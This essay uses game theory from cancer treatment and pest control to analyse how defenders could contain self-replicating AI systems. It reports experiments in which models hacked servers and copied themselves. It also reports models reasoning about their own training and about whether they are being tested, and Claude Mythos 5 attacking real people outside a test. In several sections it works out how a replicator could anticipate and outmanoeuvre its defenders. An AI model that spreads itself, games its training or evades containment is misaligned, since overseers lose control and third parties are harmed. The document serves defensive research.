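# What a defender loses when an AI replicator can model and anticipate it

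## Doctors as leaders, tumours as followers, and AI systems that copy themselves

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Economists first applied it to firms and bargainers. Biologists later extended it to animals, plants and cells, which inherit their strategies instead of choosing them. Some cancer researchers now combine the two, describing the treatment of advanced cancer as a game between a doctor, who chooses drugs and doses, and a population of tumour cells, which evolves resistance. The doctor has an advantage in this game because, unlike the cells, a doctor can think ahead.

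Farmers fighting insects and hospitals fighting bacteria are in a similar position, and perhaps anyone who had to contain an AI replicator would be too. An AI replicator is an AI system that can copy itself onto new computers and keep the copies running without human help. Like a tumour, it would be a growing, scattered population with no single point at which to stop it, but it might also be able to do what a tumour can't, which is to learn how its opponent behaves, predict the next measure and plan around it. Whether each of the doctor's advantages would survive against such an opponent depends on where that advantage comes from, so the medical theory comes first. Here, the defender is whoever tries to contain or remove the replicating population, whether a doctor, a pest manager or the institutions facing an AI replicator.

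### Best responses and two kinds of equilibrium

A policy is a player's rule for which action, or single move, to take in each situation, such as "treat until the tumour has halved, then stop". A player's best response is whatever serves it best, given what the other player does. When one player fixes its policy first and the other then gives its best response, the first is the leader and the second is the follower.

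*Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (Stein, Salvioli and colleagues, 2023) adapts these ideas to followers that evolve. The leader's action, m, may be a drug dose, a quantity of pesticide or a fishing fleet's effort. The followers have a trait u, such as their degree of drug resistance, and a population size x. For a given m, natural selection favours the trait with the highest fitness, and the population eventually settles on that trait, written u∗(m). This is the followers' best response, which selection produces without any cell choosing it. The population size also settles, at x∗(m, u). The leader has an objective Q(m, u, x), which is higher when the outcome is better for the leader. For a doctor, Q might measure the patient's quality of life.

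Stein and colleagues then compare three leaders. The naive one applies the largest m available and ignores how the population will change. A second leader allows for changes in the population's size but takes its trait as given, and so picks the m that maximises Q(m, u, x∗(m, u)) for the u of the moment. The population evolves, the leader adjusts, and if the process settles, it does so where neither side can gain by changing alone. That is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. The third leader works out the evolutionary response before acting, and maximises

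Q(m, u∗(m), x∗(m, u∗(m))).

The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets with a leading firm in the 1930s.

A small invented example shows the difference. Ignoring population size, let the dose m range from 0 to 1, and suppose that resistance comes to match the dose, so that u∗(m) = m. Let Q = m(1 − u) − m²/2, so that the drug's benefit is proportional to the dose, resistance cancels part of that benefit, and toxicity grows with the square of the dose.

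| Leader | Dose m | Resistance u, after adaptation | Result Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: assumes there will be no resistance | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Nash: adjusts to the resistance present | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| Stackelberg: allows for the resistance to come | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.167 |

The doctor in the last row has to keep the dose at 1/3. With resistance also at 1/3, the best response would be to double the dose to 2/3, and Q would rise to about 0.22 for a while. Then resistance would catch up and Q would fall to zero. Stein and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of a fishery, where heavy fishing makes fish evolve to mature at a smaller size. A manager who foresees this catches less than would maximize immediate profit, and ends up with bigger fish and more profit in the long run.

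A leader who knows u∗(m) can never do worse at the Stackelberg equilibrium than at the Nash equilibrium, because the Nash action is still available and would draw the same response. Whether the leader does any better is the subject of a theorem in the same paper. At its best action, a leader can gain nothing from a slightly larger or smaller m. For the Stackelberg leader, the sum that must come to zero contains one term that the Nash leader leaves out:

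(du∗/dm) × (∂Q/∂u + ∂Q/∂x · ∂x∗/∂u).

The first factor measures how much the followers' trait changes when the leader changes its action. The second measures how much that change matters to the leader, directly or through the size of the population. If either factor is zero, the two equilibria coincide and foresight gives the leader no advantage.

Stein and colleagues' cancer model shows both cases. In the model, quality of life falls as tumour size, resistance and dose increase. For the parameter values they chose, the highest tolerable dose lets the disease progress, while the Nash and Stackelberg doses both hold it stable. The Stackelberg dose uses less drug and results in less resistance than the Nash dose. When they remove resistance from the doctor's objective, leaving only tumour size and toxicity, the two doses become identical. These results assume a constant dose and a population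 at equilibrium. Stein and colleagues did not analyse policies that switch treatment on and off as the population crosses a threshold, which matter a good deal in practice.

The argument for the leader's advantage requires a follower that treats the leader's policy as fixed and responds as well as it can. That follower can be intelligent. Von Stackelberg's followers were firms, which can reason as well as the leader can. Moving first and looking further ahead are therefore separate advantages, and an intelligent opponent could remove the second without necessarily removing the first.

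### What the doctor has and the tumour lacks

*Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory* (Staňková, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes cancer treatment as a contest in which the doctor has two advantages. The first is that only the doctor can anticipate, meaning choose now in light of moves the other player has not yet made. Cancer cells adapt to the conditions they meet and cannot prepare for a drug that nobody has given yet. The second advantage is that the doctor moves first, by starting treatment, and selection for resistance begins only then. Some cells may already have the machinery of resistance, but it gives them no advantage against the drug until treatment starts.

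Much of the paper criticises oncologists for wasting their position as leaders. Standard treatment for cancer that has spread gives the same drug at the highest tolerable dose, in identical cycles, until scans or blood tests show the tumour growing again. Cells that adapt to one cycle have therefore adapted to all the later ones. Staňková and colleagues compare this to a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who mostly plays paper. Scissors is the right reply, but if the doctor plays nothing else, the tumour will in time play mostly rock. A doctor who changes drugs only once the tumour has progressed has become the follower. The paper likens this doctor to a dog that runs straight at a squirrel and so follows it in an arc to the nearest tree, whereas a coyote anticipates where the squirrel is going and heads for the tree.

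The standard protocol forfeits the lead because doctors pick the dose for the number of cells it kills now, without accounting for how the cells will respond. Fixing the treatment is not itself the problem, since a leader is by definition the player who fixes a policy first. In the models of Stein and colleagues, the best policy is also a constant dose, but a lower one. Staňková and colleagues go further and want treatment to vary as the tumour does. They suggest, for example, that doctors begin with short pulses of different drugs and estimate from the response to each how many cells of each type the tumour contains.

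Adaptive therapy is the best-known treatment to come out of this thinking. Doctors pause and resume a drug so that drug-sensitive cells survive and hold back the resistant ones. This relies on sensitive cells growing faster than resistant ones when the drug is absent, and so crowding them out. Staňková and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated prostate cancer in which 95 per cent of the cells are sensitive. Continuous hormone treatment quickly leaves the resistant cells free to grow. If the doctor instead stops when the tumour has shrunk by half and lets the sensitive cells grow back, the drug keeps working for longer. Because this deliberately keeps sensitive cells alive, it aims to control the tumour rather than eliminate it. Adaptive therapy works less well when resistant cells are already numerous, because a large resistant share suggests that resistance barely slows their growth.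 Doctors have tried a protocol built on such a model in patients with advanced prostate cancer.

Where a cure is possible, the same researchers propose a sequence of treatments in which adapting to the first makes the population vulnerable to the second. Researchers call this a double bind or a "sucker's gambit"; here it is called an evolutionary trap. The first drug leaves behind a small, uniform population of resistant cells, and the second attacks the feature that made them resistant. In one clinical observation consistent with this idea, small cell lung cancers that had become resistant to an immunotherapy responded much better to the chemotherapy that followed.

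Three practical advantages follow from the cells' inability to anticipate:

- Tumour cells are myopic: selection rewards what pays at once, without regard to later moves. A cell line cannot give up growth today because growth today will bring on a worse treatment next month.
- Doctors can lead the cells into an evolutionary trap, because nothing in the first step warns them of the second.
- The cells cannot learn the doctor's containment thresholds, the measured levels at which a defender starts, stops or escalates its measures. A doctor can stop treatment at half the original tumour size every time, and no cell will exploit the rule by planning for the pause.

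The first is a fact about how natural selection works, and the other two depend on it. An opponent that looks ahead would put all three in doubt, though not necessarily equally.

### AI replicators in late 2026

Worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer without human input, have existed for decades. An ordinary worm follows the steps its author wrote. An AI replicator would bring along a trained model, or find one on arrival, and could work out what to do on a machine that nobody had prepared it for. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation.

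As recently as 2025, the evidence on whether AI systems could copy themselves was piecemeal. RepliBench, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, divides replication into tasks such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it. None of the seven leading models the institute tested could do every task, and it warned that even a model that could might fail to combine them.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 experiments that researchers at Palisade Research had run by May 2026. They told a model to break into a designated server and set up a working copy of a model there, and counted a run as a success if the copy answered queries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse the task, up from 6 per cent for Opus 4,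 released in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33 per cent, while GPT-5 had never succeeded. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller Chinese model, also reached 33 per cent.

The American models run on their makers' servers and have no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so in these tests they installed a copy of a Qwen model. The last of these figures is the most telling because only the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. In a further test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, and the copies went on to Finland and then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment. In a longer series with a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third.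 Such low rates hinder a population less than an individual. In the experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), single copies often failed, but the surviving ones kept trying difficult targets until an attack worked.

The Palisade copies needed servers with expensive graphics processors, which are few and often watched. At Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether household devices would be enough, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. In one test, which concerned only the hardware, the researchers bought 15 television boxes at about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them, as Saxton (2026) recounts in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. The model produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, which is very slow.

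The other test measured spreading. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers simulated a network of eight such devices, placed an AI-driven worm on one, and tasked it with finding the other machines, copying itself to them and setting up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the fifth trial reached seven, and that GLM-5.2 was installing a separate model with 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 was thus spreading a smaller model, much as Claude had spread Qwen. Models small enough for cheap devices could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026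 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also expect a replicator on household devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days, and hard to shut down.

Both studies drew similar criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the programs, and that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread and deliberately left the target machines open. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, in remarks quoted by Nolan. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the Palisade work "a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Other experts in the same article pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would attract attention.

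The researchers acknowledge most of the limits of their experiments. Air and colleagues planted a single easy flaw in each target, left out the defences a real server would have, and told the model which machine to attack. They think finding suitable machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle for a real replicator. Zhou and Freeman call their spreading results an upper bound, and Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how fast a replicator would spread outside a laboratory.

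The objection that the programs acted on instructions has less force here, because a criminal or a state could give the same instruction that the researchers gave, and the defender would then face the same kind of population. The objection does bear on whether an AI system would start to replicate of its own accord, and Air and colleagues themselves report that the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. The worm's planner should not reassure a defender either, since a tumour has no planner.

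A defender who delays could also lose the lead, as a doctor does by waiting for a tumour to progress. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, while each copy in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes. Even a population that doubled only every three days would grow about tenfold in those ten days. This depends on speed alone, so it would hold even if the replicator did no planning.

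Neither study tested a replicator against a defender that changed its measures in response, so neither measured anticipation. The closest evidence is a side result of the Anthropic work, in which small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that their success rate at setting up a model on a new device rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. A tumour passes on the traits of its surviving cells, whereas these models passed on what earlier copies had learned, within a few generations and without the less successful copies having to die off. But the notes were about getting a model running on a device, which, unlike a defender, does not change its behaviour in response to being studied.

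## Reacting, learning and anticipating: what the adversary must be able to do

The small models that left notes for later copies were learning but not planning against anyone. People who call an adversary "intelligent" may mean that it learns or that it plans, and a defender loses different things to each kind. Four abilities matter: reacting to present pressure, learning a pattern from past pressure, anticipating moves the defender has not yet made, and committing to a policy.

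Suppose a replicator gets into a company's network with stolen passwords, and the company changes every password each Friday. If the replicator can only react, it loses access every Friday and then looks for new passwords. If it can learn, it notices the pattern after a few weeks and has another way in ready by Thursday night. A replicator that can anticipate doesn't need to see a password change first. From what it knows about security teams, it works out that a noisy break-in on Monday would lead to an emergency password change on Tuesday, so it spreads more slowly and quietly than it could. A replicator that can bind itself might set up a program that publishes the company's files as soon as the passwords change, and make sure the company knows. The company is then the follower, because it has to find its best response to the replicator's policy.

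### What each ability requires

Symbols make the difference between learning and anticipating easier to see. Let dₜ be the defender's move at time t, and rₜ the replicator's. For a player that only reacts, rₜ depends on dₜ alone. For one that learns, it depends on the whole record d₁, …, dₜ, so this player needs a memory. A player that anticipates also needs a model of the defender, meaning a rule that gives the defender's likely next move in any situation, including situations that have never come up. The next situation depends partly on what the replicator does now. The replicator can therefore compare its possible moves by the answers that each would draw, and choose the one with the largest

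payoff now + payoff at t + 1 + … + payoff at t + H.

H is the horizon, or how far ahead the player counts results. If H is zero, only the first term remains, and even a perfect model of the defender makes no difference. Predicting well and giving weight to later results are therefore separate requirements, and a replicator could predict well without giving later results any weight.

Anticipation by single copies changes the behaviour of a population only if the copies coordinate. If one copy spreads quietly while the others spread noisily, the defender still orders the emergency password change, and the quiet copy has given up growth for no gain. Binding requires more than coordination, because the copies must carry out the policy even when it no longer benefits them, and the defender must believe that they will.

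| Ability | What it requires | What the defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting | Variety among the copies, or a way to sense the present measure | Nothing: the medical theory already assumes it |
| Learning a regularity | Memory, and enough repetition to learn from | Traps and containment thresholds that it uses again and again |
| Anticipating | A model of the defender, a long horizon, and coordination between copies | The opponent's myopia, and with it traps and thresholds even at first use |
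| Binding itself to a policy | Copies that carry out the policy when it no longer pays, and a defender who knows this | The lead |

Anticipation alone does not cost the defender the lead, since a follower as intelligent as von Stackelberg's firms is still a follower.

A population that only reacts can seem to anticipate threats. Many tumours contain a few cells that resist a drug before anyone has given it. *Biological Prescience*, a review of anticipation in living things, describes how some organisms in erratic surroundings switch at random between several responses. Such variety protects a population against surprises without any prediction. It prevents the defender, here a doctor, from killing every cell, but the doctor can still steer the survivors because the mix of cells changes only in response to the current treatment.

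### Bacteria that prepare and rats that remember

Microbes sometimes prepare for conditions that have not yet arrived, an ability biologists call adaptive prediction. *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections* (Brunke and Hube, 2014) gives the example of a microbe that steps up its machinery for collecting iron while iron is plentiful. This makes sense only if present conditions are a sign that iron will soon be scarce. By contrast, *Steering Evolution Strategically* (Sandholm, 2015), a proposal to plan medical treatment with game-solving software, gives the usual view that evolution "does not look ahead in the game tree", the diagram of all possible moves and replies.

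*Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* (Roemhild and Schulenburg, 2019) discusses a well-studied case of anticipation, in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, because it may matter for treatment. In the intestine, *E. coli* meets the sugar lactose first and another sugar, maltose, about three hours later. Lactose also switches on the bacterium's genes for digesting maltose, so it can digest the maltose without delay. This response disappeared after researchers grew the bacteria on a constant supply of lactose, which suggests that preparing has a disadvantage. Yeast does something similar. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* reports that the stresses of early fermentation make domesticated yeast resistant to the later ones, but the later stresses give no resistance to the early ones. This suggests that the yeast is preparing for the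 later stresses, because a general toughening should work in both directions.

These cells act now for a later benefit, which biologists reasonably call anticipation. By the definitions used here it is learning, with the genome as the memory. Selection favored cells whose responses fitted a sequence their ancestors had met many times. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* compares the bacterium's millions of years in the intestine to a course of training. But the bacterium has no model of the intestine, so *E. coli* would still prepare for maltose if an experimenter followed the lactose with an antibiotic.

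The claim that evolution cannot anticipate therefore holds only for changes without precedent. Staňková and colleagues claim only that cancer cells cannot adapt to future conditions that differ from present and earlier ones. A doctor who repeats a sequence of treatments often enough gives up that protection. Roemhild and Schulenburg cite a mathematical model in which preparation evolves when the first event reliably signals the second, the gap between them is short, and the benefit of being ready is large. They suggest giving antibiotics in an irregular order because a fixed rotation could meet all three conditions. In one experiment they describe, viruses grew fitter under regularly alternating temperatures and less fit under random ones. Random sequences of three antibiotics have also worked very well against bacteria in the laboratory, though some did much better than others.

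Tumours have less chance to learn than bacteria do. With rare exceptions, each tumour arises from the patient's own cells and dies with the patient, so its adaptations don't pass to the next tumour. Doctors can therefore publish an evolutionary trap and use it on thousands of people. Bacteria move from patient to patient and can carry their adaptations with them. An AI replicator that escaped one defender could take its records to the next, and it could also read about any traps that defenders had published.

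Rats need far less repetition than bacteria, and one bad meal can be enough. They nibble at unfamiliar food, and a rat that eats too little poison to die will connect the taste with the illness and refuse that bait afterwards. Pest controllers call this bait shyness. Brushtail possums, a pest in New Zealand, do the same after surviving a small dose of a fast poison such as cyanide. In both species, the memory is in the animal's brain.

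Bait shyness falls far short of anticipation, and pest controllers have two ways around it. They can put out harmless food until the rats eat it freely, then add poison. They can also use poisons that stop blood from clotting, which take days to act, so the rat does not connect its illness with the meal. Both methods work because the rat learns only about the taste of the food and knows nothing about the person who put it there. An animal with a model of the pest controller would be suspicious of the free food.

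Against an opponent that learns, a partly effective measure may be worse than none, because the survivors can learn from it. A rat that has learned to avoid bait protects mainly itself, but an AI copy that survived a failed removal could send what it had learned to all the other copies, if the defender had left them a way to communicate.

### A blind worm with a planner behind it

Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, had little foresight, if any, but whoever wrote it could plan. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with the people who fought the worm, describes how it infected millions of machines. To get instructions, each infected machine generated a list of 250 internet domains every day and tried to connect to them. The author, whose identity remained unknown,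 could reach the machines by registering one of those domains.

The domain names looked random, but every machine calculated the same list, so researchers who reverse-engineered the worm could work out the lists days in advance. In early 2009 a coalition of software companies, domain registries and academics began registering or blocking the names before the worm's author could use them. They had an extreme form of the doctor's advantage because they could calculate exactly what the worm would do next. By 12 February, when the coalition announced itself as the Conficker Working Group, it had registered every name for the following ten days.

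Four days later a new version appeared that could receive updates without contacting a domain. Within weeks researchers found another, which the Rendon Group calls Conficker C and Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) calls D. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day instead of 250. Microsoft says these names would use 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .cn, which different registries control), while the Rendon Group gives both 110 and 116. Earlier versions had used no more than eight.

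The scheme still favoured the author, even though each machine would try only 500 of the 50,000 names. The defenders had 200 times as many names to block as before, and the author needed them to miss only a few. If the machines pick their 500 names at random, a single missed name reaches 500/50,000, or 1 per cent, of them in a day, and a hundred missed names reach about 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Infected machines could now also pass updates directly to one another, so reaching even 1 per cent might have been enough. Some defenders suspected that this direct exchange was the real plan and that the 50,000 names were a decoy to use up their time.

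Much of what the worm's author did was intelligent reaction. For example, the first version relied on a file from an outside website, and after researchers cut off access to that file, the second version carried its own copy. The jump to 50,000 domain names looks more like anticipation, because a smaller increase would have been enough to counter what the defenders were already doing. Spreading the names over more than a hundred registries, many of them under different national laws, made the defenders' next step harder. This is an inference from the design, since nobody has the author's own account. The defenders had some reason to think that the author was studying them, and a few worried that he or she was reading their mailing list, which had at least 300 members by late March.

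The author's planning only partly succeeded. The start date of 1 April was in the code, so the defenders knew it in advance, and in less than three weeks they persuaded most of the national registries to cooperate. In March they failed to register two names from the older lists, which let more machines upgrade to the new version. But the number of internet addresses showing infection with version C fell from over a million in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. The Rendon Group's interviewees saw keeping the author from taking control of the infected machines as their greatest success, and not cleaning those machines as their greatest failure. A year after the worm's release, the older versions were still on between five and thirteen million computers.

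The defenders could do this well because Conficker's planner was separate from the worm and connected to it mainly through the domains. A machine that lost the link went on following its last instructions, which the defenders could read. Each copy of an AI replicator would have its own planner. Cutting the links between copies would keep them from pooling what they had learned or acting together, but it would not make them predictable.

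Conficker also shows that an adversary need not acquire the four abilities in order. The worm could neither learn nor anticipate, yet it was certain to follow its policy and look for its 50,000 domain names on 1 April, whether or not doing so was still useful. That certainty helped the defenders, but with a different rule it could have helped the worm's author. It would have been harder to convince anyone that a more sophisticated worm, able to revise its policy, would stick to it.

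### What AI systems have shown so far

Current AI systems can react, and the notes between copies are a simple case of learning. Models have made threats in simulated crises, but this does not show that they could bind themselves to carrying them out. Most of the evidence on anticipation concerns how models reason about the people who train and test them.

The clearest example comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a successor to the model that had spread across Anthropic's simulated household devices, occasionally reasoned about its own training. It considered that developers might use its answers to train later models, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely afterwards. It then took this into account when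 deciding what to do. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts of routine tests. They had not tried to bring the behaviour out, and the test scenarios did not mention training.

Training changes a model according to what it does, much as treatment changes a tumour according to which cells survive. But while a cell has no awareness of selection, GLM-5.3 was reasoning about an adjustment its trainers had not yet made, and about effects that would come long after its current task. That fits the definition of anticipating better than anything a microbe does. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with goals its developers did not want could behave well during training, so that training left those goals unchanged, and pursue them later. In their examples, though, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended.

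Models also reason about whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on the institute's testing of models before release. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, adds that in 96 per cent of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it. This figure does not measure how often the model reached the right answer. If a model considered the question just as often in its ordinary work, doing so would not help it tell a test from real use.

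A model that asks whether it is being tested does not always act differently as a result. Anthropic examined the same model with tools that read its internal activity, and these linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from one set of tests. For three earlier models the share was between 32 and 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critical post about these results, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which a defender would need to know.

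The models are also often wrong about their testers. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise a safety test yet conclude that it rewards following every instruction, when it rewards refusing the dangerous ones. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A replicator that misread its defender this badly might fall into a trap that a more cautious program would have avoided by luck.

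Showing awareness in a test is not the same as planning in the real world, partly because that awareness may be closer to what *E. coli* does than it looks. During training, a model does an enormous number of tasks, each graded soon afterward, and it does better if it guesses what the grader wants. Microbes evolve to prepare for maltose under very similar conditions. Højmark and Newman's best guess fits this comparison. They think GLM-5.3's reasoning about training grew out of a habit, picked up during training, of working out how to earn the reward. Such a habit might be of little use against a security team the model had never encountered.

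This comparison is limited, because the *E. coli* response is tied to one sugar, while a language model can apply what it has learned to situations that no trainer set up. Its training data also includes a great deal about how people defend computers. Game-playing programs usually have to build their model of an opponent from that opponent's past moves. Sandholm describes methods that begin with safe play and try to exploit the opponent only at points of the game that have come up often enough to give good statistics. He intended them for doctors, but a replicator could use them against a defender. It would have few statistics at first. A published guide to handling break-ins might partly make up for this, but it would describe defenders in general, and the particular one might act differently.

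A replicator in the wild would also have to keep to its plan for days or weeks, with incomplete information about the defender's actions, and get other copies to hold back too. Reasoning about a grader within a single task requires none of this.

An experiment could test for anticipation more directly. Researchers would run the same replicator against two simulated defenders that have not yet acted, and give it a description of each one's policy. One defender will act when there are a hundred copies, and the other only when there are a thousand. A replicator that can only react or learn from experience has to treat the two alike until one of them acts. If the tested replicator spreads more slowly against the first defender from the start, it is anticipating, and the growth it gives up measures how much weight it puts on the future.

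## How much anticipation costs: exploitation gain and guaranteed value

When an adversary starts to learn or plan, the defender's results get worse for two reasons. The adversary stops making mistakes that the defender had benefited from, and the defender may keep using a policy that worked only because of those mistakes. The defender can recover the second loss by changing policy but cannot avoid the first. A small invented game shows how to measure each loss.

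### Two servers and one guard

A defender has two servers, A and B, and can guard only one at a time. An attack on a guarded server does no damage. The defender loses 3 if A is attacked while unguarded, and 1 if B is. The attacker picks one server and wants to do as much damage as possible.

Suppose a blind attacker, which knows nothing about the guard, attacks each server half the time. The defender's best policy is always to guard A. Attacks on A fail, attacks on B cause a loss of 1, and the average loss is 0.5. If the attacker learns this policy, it attacks B every time and the loss rises to 1.

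The defender can limit the damage by choosing at random which target to guard before each attack. Let p be the probability that it guards A. The average loss is then 3(1 − p) from an attack on A and p from an attack on B. An attacker who knows p will choose the target with the larger average loss, so the defender minimizes that loss by making the two equal. This happens at p = 3/4, where the average loss is 0.75 whatever the attacker does or knows.

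| Defender's policy | Average loss to a blind attacker | Average loss to an attacker who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guard A nine times in ten | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Guard A three times in four | 0.75 | 0.75 |

No policy can guarantee a loss below 0.75, because an attacker who hits A a quarter of the time does that much damage wherever the guard is. The defender's guaranteed value, the most it can secure whatever the opponent does, is therefore −0.75. Its exploitation gain is what it gets above this value by relying on a weakness in the opponent. Always guarding A gives the defender −0.5 against the blind attacker, so the exploitation gain is −0.5 − (−0.75) = 0.25.

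The attacker's learning raised the loss by 0.5 in all. Half of this rise is the exploitation gain, which disappears whatever the defender does next. The other half comes from continuing to guard A all the time, and the defender gets it back by switching to three times in four. Game theorists call this avoidable part the policy's exploitability, the amount by which its worst result falls short of the guaranteed value. So for any policy, when a weak opponent becomes a perfect one,

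total loss = exploitation gain + exploitability.

Whether to take the gain while it lasts depends on how likely the attacker is to know the policy already. If that probability is q, and the defender guards A at least three quarters of the time, its average loss is

(1 − q)(1.5 − p) + qp.

When q is below one half, this is smallest at p = 1, so the defender should always guard A. When q is above one half, it should guard A three-quarters of the time.

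If the attacks continue, a defender can also begin by exploiting the attacker and stop when the attacker changes. Over 20 attacks by a blind attacker, always guarding A saves 5 on average compared with the safe policy. If the attacker then learns, and the defender needs to see eight attacks in a row on B before it concludes that the attacker has changed, it loses 2 of the 5 it saved. This works only if the defender can withstand the losses it takes before it detects the change. A single successful attack by an AI replicator might put copies permanently out of the defender's reach.

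### Policies that lose nothing by being known

The two-server game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) describes how John von Neumann analysed such games by imagining two versions of each. In one, the first player chooses its policy openly and the second player replies. In the other, the order is reversed. His minimax theorem shows that both versions have the same value. A player who has built its policy for the worst case in a zero-sum game therefore loses nothing when the opponent learns it.

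Sandholm proposes the same approach for medicine, where a doctor could plan as though the disease will take the worst course for the patient. If it takes any other course, the patient can only do better than planned. The doctor also needs to know much less about how the disease behaves.

Von Neumann's second player knows the odds but not how each random choice turns out. A replicator already inside the network might be able to see which server was guarded at that moment and attack the other one. The defender would then lose p + 3(1 − p) on average, so its best policy would be to always guard A and lose 1. In this game, publishing the odds doesn't increase the defender's average loss, but letting the attacker watch the guard raises it by 0.25 per attack.

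Planning for the worst also means giving up the exploitation gain, and Sandholm thinks this is too cautious against a disease, because evolution is myopic. One compromise he describes, which he developed with the game theorist Sam Ganzfried, is for a player to risk only what the opponent has already given away. In the two-server game the defender never has anything to risk, because the safe policy loses 0.75 to every attack. But suppose there is a third server, C, which the defender never guards and where an attack causes a loss of only 0.1. An attacker who hits C gives the defender a gift of 0.65. The defender can risk 0.25 of it by guarding A for certain the next time. Even if the attacker then hits B, the total loss from the two attacks is 1.1, compared with the 1.5 that the safe policy would allow. The method is safe even if the gift was bait, because the defender never risks more than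 it has received.

### When being known helps the leader

A defender and a replicator may share some interests. For example, both might prefer that the replicator run quietly on a few machines rather than be hunted on thousands. In such a game, the defender can do better if the replicator knows the defender's policy.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example that fits an invented story about inspections well. In each cell below, the defender's payoff comes first and the replicator's second.

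| | Replicator spreads fast | Replicator stays small |
|---|---|---|
| Defender does not inspect | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Defender inspects | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Inspecting lowers the defender's payoff by 1 whatever the replicator does. If the two choose simultaneously, the only Nash equilibrium is therefore that the defender never inspects and the replicator spreads fast, which gives each a payoff of 1. If the defender instead publicly commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time, the replicator can expect a little under 0.5 from spreading fast and a little over 0.5 from staying small, so it stays small. The defender's expected payoff rises to almost 2.5.

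The defender's guaranteed value in this game is 1, which it can secure by never inspecting. The extra 1.5 from committing to its inspection policy depends on the replicator knowing the policy, believing it and working out the best response, not on any weakness in the replicator. A replicator that ignored the inspections would spread fast, and the defender would get about 0.5, less than if it had never inspected. This defender therefore does better against an intelligent adversary than a stupid one. But it must be bound to the policy, because once the replicator has decided to stay small, the defender would get 3 by skipping the inspections.

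von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in any finite two-player game, a leader does at least as well as it would in Nash equilibrium. The reason is the same as for a doctor leading a tumour: the leader can always commit to its Nash policy. The difficulty in the proof is that a follower may have several equally good responses, some of them bad for the leader. As Leonardos and Melolidakis explain, the leader can usually settle the matter by giving up a tiny amount, as the defender does by inspecting slightly more than half the time instead of exactly half.

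Leonardos and Melolidakis also found that a leader can do no better than its guaranteed value in games of pure conflict and in a somewhat larger class, where a player who improves its own result by changing its action can never improve the other's. The inspection game is outside that class because both players gain if the replicator stops spreading fast while the defender is inspecting. They also found that, except in games with certain kinds of ties, the best policy to commit to is a random one when leading beats every Nash equilibrium. A defender that always takes the same action may therefore miss some of the value of leading.

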